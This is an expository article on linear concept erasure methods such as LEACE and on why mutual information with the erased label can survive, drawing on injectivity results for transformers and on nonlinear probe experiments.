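# Why Shannon mutual information barely changes under linear concept erasure

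## Linear erasure, mutual information and the apparent contradiction

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, the activation X (many papers say "representation"). Activations can often be used to work out properties of the input that nobody trained the network to report, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, or the gender of the person a text describes. Such a property is called a concept label, Z. To test for it, researchers train a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from X. A linear probe scores each possible label by a weighted sum of the coordinates of X plus a constant. Nonlinear probes include small neural networks and decision trees.

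Linear concept erasure edits activations so that linear probes can no longer detect a concept in them. People use it to make classifiers fairer, by keeping them from relying on gender or race, and to study how removing a concept changes a network's output. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a method of that name (least-squares concept erasure) and tested it on BERT, a language model from Google. They took short biographies annotated with gender and profession, computed one last-layer activation for each, and removed a single direction from those activations. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe, then predicted gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier for profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

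Shannon mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, can be exactly as high after linear erasure as before, so gender may still be encoded in the activations even when linear classifiers can no longer predict it. This tension is already present in the motivation for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues start from the premise that if a network uses a concept, its internal states must have significant mutual information with that concept, but their guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selects its models by leakage to a linear probe, then adds two stronger checks because the LEACE guarantee does not make edited activations statistically independent of the concept. The first check fits linear probes separately within each class of the main task, and the second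 uses a nonlinear probe.

### What a rank-one erasure removes

Take activations with d coordinates. A rank-one erasure multiplies each of them by the matrix

P = I − abᵀ, with bᵀa = 1,

where I is the identity matrix and a and b are vectors of length d. Written out, Px = x − (bᵀx)a. The number bᵀx measures how much of a there is in x, and the map subtracts that much of a. The condition bᵀa = 1 makes the subtraction complete, since Pa = a − a = 0, and a second application changes nothing, so P is a projection. "Rank-one" describes the part that goes, abᵀ, which has rank one. P itself has rank d − 1. In the base version of BERT, where d = 768, it keeps 767 dimensions.

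Two activations x and x′ project to the same point exactly when P(x − x′) = 0, which happens only when x − x′ is a multiple of a. The vector b doesn't affect this condition, only where the projected points lie. The projection is orthogonal when b = a/(aᵀa) and oblique otherwise.

LEACE computes the erasure from the data. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and let C be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and the label, coded with one indicator variable per class. Let W = (Σ^½)⁺ be the whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction in which they vary at all (the sign ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse). The map is then

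r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WC. In words: centre and whiten the activation, keep the part that correlates with the label, undo the whitening, and subtract the result from x. Belrose and colleagues prove that among all affine maps that prevent linear prediction of Z, this one has the smallest mean squared change.

For a two-valued label the formula becomes a rank-one erasure with a constant shift. Each column of C equals the probability of a class times the gap between that class's mean activation and the overall mean. With two classes both gaps lie along δ = E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0], the difference of the two class means. So δ spans the column space of C, and the formula reduces to

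r(x) = x − abᵀ(x − E[X]), with a = δ and b = Σ⁺δ / (δᵀΣ⁺δ).

The removed direction is therefore the difference of the class means. Removing it makes the two means equal, and by a theorem in the same paper, no linear predictor beats a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. The covariance matrix affects the erasure only through b. Mean Projection, an earlier method that Belrose and colleagues discuss, removes the same direction orthogonally, so it merges exactly the same pairs of activations as LEACE but sends each pair to a different point than LEACE does.

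Erasing a label with more values removes more directions. For part-of-speech tags in 18 categories, LEACE lowered the rank of BERT's activations by 17. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, repeatedly trains a probe and projects out the directions it uses. Twenty rounds of this lowered the rank by 360 and still left the tags partly predictable.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon's measure starts from uncertainty. The entropy of the label is

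H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

with the sum running over its possible values. A verb that is singular half the time and plural half the time has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an observer who has seen the activation: compute the entropy of Z at each value of X, then average over the values of X. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

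I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Suppose the activation takes only two values, u and v, equally often, and the verb is plural in 90% of cases with u and singular in 90% of cases with v. The entropy of Z that remains given either value is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so I(X;Z) is about 0.53 bits. If each activation fully determined the label, H(Z|X) would be zero and I(X;Z) would equal its maximum, H(Z), which is one bit here.

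I(X;Z), the mutual information between the activations and a two-valued label, never exceeds one bit, however many dimensions the activations have. The mutual information between a network's input and its activations is a different quantity, which can be infinite when the inputs are continuous and the network is deterministic.

H(Z|X) can't be measured directly in a real network, so Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) estimated it with probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. It is never below H(Z|X), so H(Z) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(X;Z). For English part-of-speech tags, they estimated H(Z) at 3.61 bits. Their multilayer probe on BERT activations had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations have at least about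 3.38 bits of information about the tag, sampling error aside. A worse probe would give a smaller, looser bound for the same activations.

After erasure, a linear probe's best cross-entropy equals H(Z), so the probe gives only the lower bound I(X;Z) ≥ 0, which holds for any two variables. The probe's failure sets no upper limit on I(X;Z), so it does not contradict high mutual information.

### The data processing inequality, applied in both directions

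Erasure is a function applied to X, and a general theorem governs what functions can do to mutual information. The data processing inequality states that for any function f,

I(f(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

To prove this for discrete activations, let Y = f(X) and consider all the activations that f maps to one point y. Given only y, the distribution of Z is the average of the label distributions of those activations, weighted by how often each occurs. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Hence H(Z|Y) ≥ H(Z|X), and subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). Equality holds when f merges only activations that have the same label distribution. If f merges two equally frequent activations, one always singular and the other always plural, the uncertainty about Z at that point rises from zero to one bit.

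An injective function merges nothing. It never sends two different activations to the same point, so some function g undoes it on its range: g(f(x)) = x. Apply the inequality once to f and once to g:

I(X;Z) ≥ I(f(X);Z) ≥ I(g(f(X));Z) = I(X;Z).

The two ends of the chain are equal, so every step in it is an equality, and an injective map preserves mutual information with any label. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument to BERT. They assumed that no two words in context ever receive the same activation, and concluded that the activations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does. Since this answers in advance whether the activations contain syntactic information, they urged the field to study how easily that information can be extracted instead. They supported their assumption with a plausibility argument about countably many sentences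 in a continuous space. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved that the map from prompts to hidden states is almost surely injective in transformers, including trained ones.

The theorem puts no limit on how complicated g is or how long it takes to compute, and this is where Shannon information and linear prediction differ. A linear map with a linear inverse preserves both. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this for a soft filter that shrinks some directions of the activation without deleting any. After the filter, a newly fitted linear readout can reproduce every score that was available before by changing its weights and constant, although in practice regularisation and limited data can still hurt the fitted probe. A rank-one erasure has no linear inverse, because P sends the whole line through a to zero, but it may still have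 an inverse on the activations that actually occur.

### Both measurements on four activations

An example small enough to check by hand shows both results. It has four equally likely inputs, two with plural verbs and two with singular verbs, and its activations have two coordinates.

| Input | Label | Activation | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plural | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | plural | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |
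| 3 | singular | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | singular | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before the edit, the sign of the first coordinate gives the label, so a linear probe can easily recover it. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the removed direction is δ = (2, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated here, so LEACE coincides with the orthogonal projection and sets the first coordinate to zero. Both class means are now (0, 0). Logistic regression can then do no better than assign a probability of one half to each label on every input, which gives a cross-entropy of one bit, the same as without access to the activations.

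The four edited points are still distinct, and each has only one label, so H(Z|PX) is zero and I(PX;Z) is one bit, the same as before the edit. The function g restores the lost coordinate by setting it to 1 where the second coordinate is 2 or −2, and to −1 where it is 1 or −1. No linear function can do this, because the plural points lie on both sides of the singular ones. A nonlinear probe that uses the absolute value of the second coordinate recovers the label every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) lists a nonlinear adversary's ability to retrieve the concept among the known limitations of linear erasure.

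A linear classifier can still beat chance accuracy after the edit. For example, a threshold set by hand at 1.5 on the second coordinate would classify three of the four edited points correctly. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises in training, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy also fell to chance on the BERT biographies, but that is a measurement on one dataset and the theorem does not guarantee it.

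### Three responses

None of this arithmetic is in dispute. The disagreement is over which quantity an erasure method ought to bring to zero.

One response replaces mutual information with usable information. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) regard I(X;Z) = 0 as a stronger condition than linear erasure needs, and count only the information that the best classifier in a chosen family can extract. A second response keeps full statistical independence as the standard. *MUtE* (2026) defines the goal of erasure this way, so an edit succeeds only if the edited activations have the same distribution for every label. A third response keeps Shannon's formula but applies it either to activations with added noise or, as Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) do in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, to an altered distribution in which the removed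 and remaining components are independent.

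## Why a projection keeps all label information when the inputs are discrete

The four activations in the earlier table stayed distinct after erasure because their second coordinates happened to differ. When a network computes its activations from text, distinct activations also stay distinct when almost any direction is removed. A short counting argument shows why, assuming only that the network is deterministic.

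A text is a finite string of tokens, the words and word fragments in the network's vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is finite, there are only finitely many texts of each length, so we can list all possible texts, shortest first. A set whose members can be listed this way is countable. A network with fixed weights and no random component always computes the same activation for the same text, so there cannot be more activations than texts. The set of all possible activations, A, is therefore also countable, even though its members are vectors of real numbers. Guerner and colleagues point this out in a footnote, and it is why their formula for mutual information is a sum over activations and not an integral.

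Now let P remove the direction a. It merges two activations x and x′ only if x − x′ is a multiple of a, so each pair of distinct activations rules out exactly one direction. A countable set has countably many pairs, and together they rule out at most countably many directions. In two or more dimensions the possible directions form a continuum, in which any countable subset has measure zero. Someone who draws a at random, from any distribution with a density, has probability zero of hitting a direction that merges anything. For every other direction P is injective on A, and the data processing inequality, applied once to P and once to its inverse, gives

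I(PX;Z) = I(X;Z).

The equality is exact. It holds for every label at once, because the choice of a does not depend on Z, and for every distribution over texts. The argument does not apply to activations with a continuous density, because their differences can point in every direction. It also requires coordinates to be exact real numbers.

Projecting the points in the plane with integer coordinates (m, n) along the direction (√2, −1) leaves only the number m + n√2. Because √2 is irrational, no two of these points share the same number, so it determines both coordinates. A projection merges some of these points only if its direction is vertical or has rational slope, and there are only countably many such directions. However, the projected values lie arbitrarily close together, with infinitely many in every interval.

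Even projecting onto a single line keeps all label information, for almost every choice of line. Such a projection keeps only the number wᵀx for some vector w, and it merges two different activations x and x′ only when w is perpendicular to x − x′. For each pair, the vectors w that do this form a hyperplane, which has measure zero in d dimensions. Discrete inputs give only countably many pairs, and countably many hyperplanes together still have measure zero, so almost every w sends different activations to different numbers. In the base version of BERT, one could delete 767 of the 768 dimensions, choosing the remaining line at random, and lose no Shannon information about part of speech, gender or any other label. The number of deleted dimensions therefore doesn't indicate how much Shannon information an edit has removed.

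Guerner and colleagues reached a similar result with a toy example in which one axis of the activation space encodes a verb's number and the other its lemma, or dictionary form. The only words that occur are "goes", with probability 0.7, and "walk", with probability 0.3. Deleting the number axis leaves 0.88 bits about number, the label's whole entropy, because the lemma determines the number. They attribute this to a spurious correlation between the removed and the remaining component. By the counting argument, such dependence is normal. Whenever P is injective on A, the remaining component determines the entire activation, including the part that P removed, whether or not the two have any linguistic connection.

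### How much of the text an activation contains

The equality I(PX;Z) = I(X;Z) only compares the activation before and after the edit. The network might already have lost the label by mapping a plural and a singular sentence to the same vector. Pimentel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no two words in context share an activation. They call this assumption mild, and add that even vectors sampled from a Gaussian would coincide with probability zero.

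The assumption makes BERT a bijection between sentences and their sequences of activations. A single word's activation is enough to identify the sentence, since no other sentence produces that vector. If P is injective on the activations, each word in its sentence also has a unique edited activation, so the edited vector has as much information about the label as the original text.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They compared BERT with vectors that depend only on the word. With perfect probes, BERT's advantage would equal I(T;S|W), the information that the sentence S adds about a syntactic label T once the word W is known. That quantity depends on the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for any network that satisfied the uniqueness assumption.

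In their measurements, trained probes fell short of perfect ones. In theory BERT can never have less information about a tag than fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, because BERT's activation identifies the word, whose fastText vector can then be looked up. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary mapping from a finite training set.

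The uniqueness assumption needs support, because having countably many inputs does not guarantee that each gets its own activation. A continuous space has room for a different activation for every sentence, but a particular network may still give two sentences the same one. For example, a network that averaged context-free word vectors would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same activation.

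### Proofs and tests for transformers

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved the assumption for one large class of networks. They showed that, with probability one over the initial weights, different prompts have different activations at the last token position. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each position's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, with a finite vocabulary and context length. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning roughly that a convergent power series describes it near each point. The usual attention and normalisation operations meet this condition, as do smooth activation functions such as GELU. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

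The proof resembles the counting argument, with the network's weights in place of the removed direction. For any two distinct prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same activation still has measure zero. Training does not move the weights onto this set, because a gradient step is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero and so cannot map a distribution with a density onto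 a set of measure zero.

The theorem does not cover BERT, because each position in BERT attends to words on both sides. Collisions are also easy to construct, since prompts that differ only by swapping two vocabulary items become indistinguishable if those items have the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last-token activation of each layer separately. This is useful for erasure because people often edit intermediate layers. For each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same activation under all weights, or almost all weights give every prompt a distinct activation. The paper also lists common training practices that the proof does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates, so the theorem describes an idealised version of how people train large models.

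Later work builds on these results. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) starts from injectivity at every layer to analyze how much hidden states reveal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from activations to output distributions, so that a model's exact next-token probabilities would also identify the prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, The Pile and Python code, and compared about five billion pairs of last-token activations, counting any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found none in any model or layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every vocabulary token to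 each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. The search could not cover all prompts, but it targeted those where collisions seemed most likely. Von Strauss found a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers, after rounding activations in Llama-3 and Qwen models to 4 bits, but none after rounding to 8 bits.

### Computing the inverse

An injective map has an inverse, but the proof doesn't give a practical way to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the activations of all its positions at one layer. The activation at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. At the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one produces the observed activation. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position. For a prompt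 of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took about 3,900 seconds. SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the activations is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of two candidates. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts and tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

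The same search would work on erased activations. Someone who knows the model and P can apply P to each candidate's activation before comparing it with the erased one. If P is injective on the candidates, only the right token matches exactly, and they can read the label from the recovered text. This search is a concrete example of the function g that undoes an erasure. It requires running the model up to the edited layer many times, which is very different from taking a weighted sum of coordinates. Nikolaou and colleagues did not try it on erased activations.

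Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector by gradient descent until the model's activation matched the target, then chose the nearest suitable token. On ten-token web prompts, this recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Most errors were on frequent function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and ran about 47 times faster than the more accurate of these two settings.

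Both methods use one activation per token. Recovering a long text from a single vector is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze small language models and trained decoders to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last token's final activation. The decoders got 5.0% of the tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% for an untrained transformer, and 33.5% for a transformer trained to reproduce its input.

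Badger concludes that language model embeddings usually contain little information about the input. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem because his results measure what a decoder can learn within a fixed compute budget, and they set no upper limit on mutual information. He accepts that practically all language models are invertible on a finite set of inputs, but he counts a model as invertible in practice only if someone can find the inverse with about 96 hours of computation on a V100 graphics processor.

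### When the removed direction comes from the data

Mean projection and LEACE compute the removed direction from activations, as the difference of the class means, rather than drawing it at random. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a statement that holds for almost every direction could still fail for every direction these methods can return. There are only countably many finite labelled datasets of text, and for a given network each yields one fitted direction, so the possible directions form a countable set, which has measure zero.

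Erasure can destroy label information in the smallest possible dataset, which has one text per class. The difference between the class means is then the difference between the two activations, so removing it merges them and destroys the whole bit. With more texts, two activations x and x′ merge only if x − x′ is parallel to the difference between the class means, which averages over many activations. That would be a coincidence, because in 768 dimensions it requires 767 separate equations to hold.

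Consider four equally likely activations in the plane, with two plural ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and two singular ones at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so erasure removes the horizontal direction and leaves only the second coordinate, y. Each value of y belongs to one plural and one singular input, so the information about the label falls from one bit to zero. Slightly changing one point's y-value can break this coincidence.

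If we move one point of each class slightly, to (1, 1.001) and (−1, −1.002), the class means become (1, 0.0005) and (−1, −0.001), and their difference is (2, 0.0015). Projecting out this difference leaves y − 0.00075x, where x and y are the first and second coordinates.

| Label | Original point | Surviving value | Point after the move | Surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1.001) | 1.00025 |
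| plural | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | −1.00075 |
| singular | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 1.00075 |
| singular | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1.002) | −1.00125 |

After the move, both classes have a mean of −0.00025, so linear guardedness holds exactly. All four values differ, so the mutual information is one bit. Both plural values are 0.0005 closer to the common mean than the singular ones, so a classifier that measures this distance recovers the label every time. Shifting two points by a thousandth or two has raised the mutual information after erasure directly from its minimum to its maximum.

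This result depends on the shifts being unequal. If the singular point had moved to (−1, −1.001) instead, the surviving values would have been 1.0005 and −1.0005 in both classes, and no label information would have remained. A small disturbance does not automatically separate the points, because the fitted direction turns with them. In this example, both plural–singular pairs merge as long as the four points form a parallelogram. Independent random shifts of all four points would break the parallelogram with probability one.

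For real networks, it is therefore plausible but unproven that removing a fitted direction merges no two activations. The theorems of Nikolaou and colleagues and of von Strauss don't cover this claim, because they concern unedited activations. Their method might extend to it. For a fixed labelled dataset, the difference of the class means depends analytically on the weights, and so does the condition that x − x′ is parallel to it, so the condition holds either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. Finishing the proof would require finding, for each pair of texts, one choice of weights at which the condition fails. This is not always possible, as the dataset with one text per class shows.

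### Why LEACE and mean projection leave the same information

Whatever a fitted direction does to the information, LEACE and mean projection do the same. Write r for the LEACE map and M for mean projection, which removes δ, the difference of the class means, orthogonally. The LEACE output r(x) differs from x only by a multiple of δ, and M deletes any such multiple, so M(r(x)) = M(x). For the same reason r(M(x)) = r(x). Each edited activation can thus be computed from the other, and the data processing inequality, used in both directions, gives

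I(r(X);Z) = I(M(X);Z).

This needs no countability and no luck with directions. It also holds for activations with a continuous density.

The two methods distort the activations by different amounts. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this in *LEACE* with four equally likely points: (1, 2) and (−1, 0) in one class, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) in the other. The class means differ only in the second coordinate. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which partly predicts the second, for a mean squared change of 1. Both methods merge (1, 2) with (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with (−1, −2), reducing the information about the class from one bit to zero.

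A new probe could first convert one kind of output into the other, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, and their output depends on where the points lie. Belrose and colleagues saw this effect when they erased part-of-speech information at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, an orthogonal projection method that extends mean projection to labels with more than two values. Both methods remove the same subspace at the first edited layer, but their inputs differ at later layers. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69.

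## When removing one direction does destroy label information

The counting argument does not cover activations with a continuous density, such as Gaussian vectors. For any removed direction a, the density covers whole segments of lines parallel to a, and P merges all the points on each segment, so P is not injective. Merging two activations destroys information about the label if their label probabilities differ.

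### An exact formula for the loss

The erasure discards the number bᵀX and keeps PX. Together they give back the activation, since X = PX + (bᵀX)a, so the pair has exactly as much information about the label as X. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in a pair into what one part provides alone and what the other part adds to it:

I(X;Z) = I(PX;Z) + I(bᵀX; Z | PX).

The last term is the reduction in uncertainty about Z from learning bᵀX when PX is already known. Moving I(PX;Z) to the left and writing the last term as a difference of entropies gives the loss:

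I(X;Z) − I(PX;Z) = I(bᵀX; Z | PX) = H(Z|PX) − H(Z|X).

The loss therefore depends on how much label information the removed coordinate adds to the others, not on how much it carries by itself. Removing a coordinate that fully determines the label loses no label information if the remaining coordinates also determine it. The formula is consistent with the result for discrete inputs. When P is injective, PX determines bᵀX, so bᵀX adds no information and the loss is zero.

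The loss is small only if the remaining coordinates predict the label about as well as the whole activation does, and having many of them does not ensure this. *On The Estimation Of Mutual Information* (Carrara and Ernst, 2019) points out that adding variables that are independent of everything else leaves mutual information unchanged. An activation can keep 767 such coordinates and still lose the label information that was in the removed one.

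### Two Gaussian examples

Suppose singular and plural verbs are equally common, and the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with 768 independent coordinates of variance one. The classes differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, which is 1 for plural verbs and −1 for singular ones. If that coordinate has value t, the verb is plural with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵗ). Averaging the entropy of this probability over the distribution of t gives H(Z|X) ≈ 0.51 bits, so I(X;Z) is about 0.49 bits. The best classifier checks the sign of t and is right 84% of the time.

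The difference of the class means lies along the first coordinate, so LEACE and mean projection both remove that coordinate. The other 767 coordinates have the same distribution in both classes, so I(PX;Z) is exactly zero and no classifier can beat chance. The same holds for any covariance matrix that the two classes share, because Gaussians with equal means and covariances are the same distribution.

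Removing one direction can destroy all the label information even when that information is spread across several coordinates. Carrara and Ernst use two five-dimensional Gaussians with means of 1 and −1 and unit variance. If the means differ in every coordinate and the coordinates are independent, the activations contain about 0.95 bits of information about the class. Deleting one coordinate leaves 0.91 bits, but removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) leaves none.

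The result also does not depend on the Gaussian shape. It holds whenever the label only shifts the activation by a fixed vector, because removing that vector's direction removes the shift. The parallelogram in the previous section had this structure only because its four points paired up exactly. With a density, one label's distribution has to be a shifted copy of the other's, but individual samples do not have to pair up.

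Erasing all the label information requires the true class means, but in practice people estimate them from a sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the label has a strong linear signal, the squared size of the mean difference left on new data grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. In the 768-dimensional example, fitting the direction on 7,200 activations would leave about 0.07 bits of label information.

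The result reverses if the classes also differ in spread, with each of the 768 independent coordinates having variance 1 for singular verbs and 1.5 for plural verbs. The means still differ only in the first coordinate, which the erasure removes. The other 767 coordinates have mean zero in both classes, so a linear probe cannot use them, and each one alone gives only about 0.015 bits about the label.

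Together, however, they almost determine it. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap of two densities p₀ and p₁:

BC = ∫ √(p₀(y) p₁(y)) dy.

It is 1 for identical densities and 0 for densities that never overlap. If a label has probability q, its entropy is at most 2√(q(1−q)) bits. Averaging this bound over all values of PX gives, for two equally likely classes,

H(Z|PX) ≤ BC.

For one coordinate with mean zero and variances 1 and 1.5, the coefficient is √(2√1.5 / 2.5), or about 0.98985. The coefficients of independent coordinates multiply, so the coefficient for all 767 is 0.98985⁷⁶⁷, or about 0.0004. The loss is at most H(Z|PX), which is no larger than this coefficient, so the erasure loses at most 0.0004 bits, no matter how far apart the class means were.

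A simple nonlinear classifier can use the remaining information. The sum of the 767 squared coordinates averages 767 for singular verbs and 1,150.5 for plural ones, with standard deviations of about 39 and 59. A threshold near 920 is almost four standard deviations from either average.

Both examples keep 767 coordinates and satisfy linear guardedness, yet the first leaves no label information and the second leaves at least 0.9996 bits. The second retains this much only because each coordinate adds independent evidence. 767 copies of one coordinate would give about 0.015 bits in total.

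### Activations near a low-dimensional surface

Activations might also fill only a thin part of the d-dimensional space, such as a smooth surface with k dimensions. Specifying two points on the surface takes 2k numbers, while specifying a direction takes d − 1. If 2k is less than d − 1, the directions that join two points of the surface have measure zero among all directions, so removing a random direction almost surely merges no two points. This dimension count is the central step in a standard proof of Whitney's embedding theorem. For d = 768, the condition holds for surfaces of up to 383 dimensions.

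Keeping the label information requires even less. Fix one activation x. The directions from x to other points of the surface take only k numbers to specify, so if k is less than d − 1, a random direction has probability zero of joining x to another such point. Therefore, for almost every direction, the activations that P merges with others have total probability zero. For example, the shadow of a bent wire on a wall may cross itself at a few places, where the projection merges two points, but a randomly chosen point on the wire almost never falls on a crossing. Wu and Verdú (2010) proved related results for much more general sets in their theory of almost lossless analog compression, which allows the decoder a small probability of error.

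Some measurements suggest that real activations are low-dimensional in this sense. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) estimated the local dimension of activations from the distances between neighbours. It found between 34 and 53 dimensions, in spaces with at least 768, on a dataset about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the activations lay exactly on smooth surfaces of that dimension, removing a random direction would merge none of them. The estimates can't establish that they do, because they come from finite samples. If the activations scatter even slightly in every direction, they have a density again, and the information lost depends on how much the scatter blurs the distinctions that remain after the removal.

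A direction fitted to the labels may also be far from random. Suppose plural verbs lie on a horizontal circle at height 1 and singular verbs on an identical circle directly below it, at height −1. Each circle is one-dimensional, so removing a random direction keeps the whole bit of label information. But the class means differ only in height, so mean projection and LEACE remove the vertical direction. This puts one circle on top of the other and leaves no label information. If one circle were slightly wider, the same erasure would keep the whole bit, although an observer would need enough precision to tell the two radii apart.

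Whether a fitted erasure destroys information therefore depends on both the dimension of the surface and whether the two classes are shifted copies of each other. Avitan and colleagues found evidence against a single constant shift for sycophancy. The direction that best separated the classes in a small neighbourhood often made a large angle with the direction that separated them overall.

### From densities to held-out probes

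A finite set of texts can look exactly like a sample from a density. For example, a million texts, each with one label, might have activations that scatter like the first Gaussian example. If these texts are the entire population, the activations have one bit of information about the label both before and after erasure, because every edited point is still distinct and has one label. If they are a sample from the Gaussian density, the activations have 0.49 bits before erasure and none after it. Researchers can see the difference by training a probe on half the texts and testing it on the other half. After erasure, the probe may memorise the training points, but it will do no better than chance on new ones.

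Papers on erasure use both discrete and continuous descriptions of representations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) states its entropy theorems for discrete variables but describes the neural representations in its experiments as continuous. For text, the discrete description is literally correct, but the continuous one often better predicts what someone can learn from a sample of labelled activations.

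For a nonlinear probe trained on the erased activations, H(Z) minus the held-out cross-entropy is a lower bound on the surviving information, just as it is for unedited activations. The cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the information that erasure destroyed, because by the formula for the loss, that information cannot exceed H(Z|PX), which cannot exceed the cross-entropy. Subtracting one probe's estimate after erasure from another's before erasure does not reliably bound the loss, since either probe may have missed some information.

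Many papers report only accuracy, which still gives weaker versions of both bounds. For a two-valued label and a probe with error rate e, Fano's inequality states that

H(Z|PX) ≤ h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e).

At least H(Z) − h(e) bits therefore survive, and erasure has destroyed at most h(e) bits.

General-purpose estimators of mutual information are poor substitutes for probes here. Carrara and Ernst tested a widely used estimator based on nearest-neighbour distances. Multiplying one of two Gaussian variables by 100,000 made the estimates useless, although rescaling leaves the true value unchanged. Adding pure noise variables also lowered the estimates. An erasure changes both the scale and the number of informative coordinates, so a drop in such an estimate might come from the estimator alone.

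### What nonlinear probes recover

*LEACE* tested for gender in BERT representations of biographies only with logistic regression, so its results give no positive lower bound on the gender information that remained after erasure. Later papers provide better evidence because they train nonlinear probes on activations edited with LEACE or iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

Avitan and colleagues tested erasure on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took activations from the middle layer and erased one of three labels: sycophancy, the gender of a biography's subject, or the safety of a model's response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from 7,200 edited activations and tested it on 2,400 others. After LEACE, its average accuracy was 74.3% for gender, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common class. It averaged 73.2% for safety,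 compared with 51.0% for guessing this way, and 69.3% for sycophancy, compared with 56.0%.

The paper reports accuracy and not cross-entropy. The last two columns below convert its figures into bits with Fano's inequality, ignoring sampling error.

| Model and label | Guessing the common class | Probe after LEACE | Bits left, at least | Bits lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 55.1% | 92.0% | 0.59 | 0.40 |
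| Llama-3.2-3B, gender | 53.9% | 88.9% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 51.0% | 83.7% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
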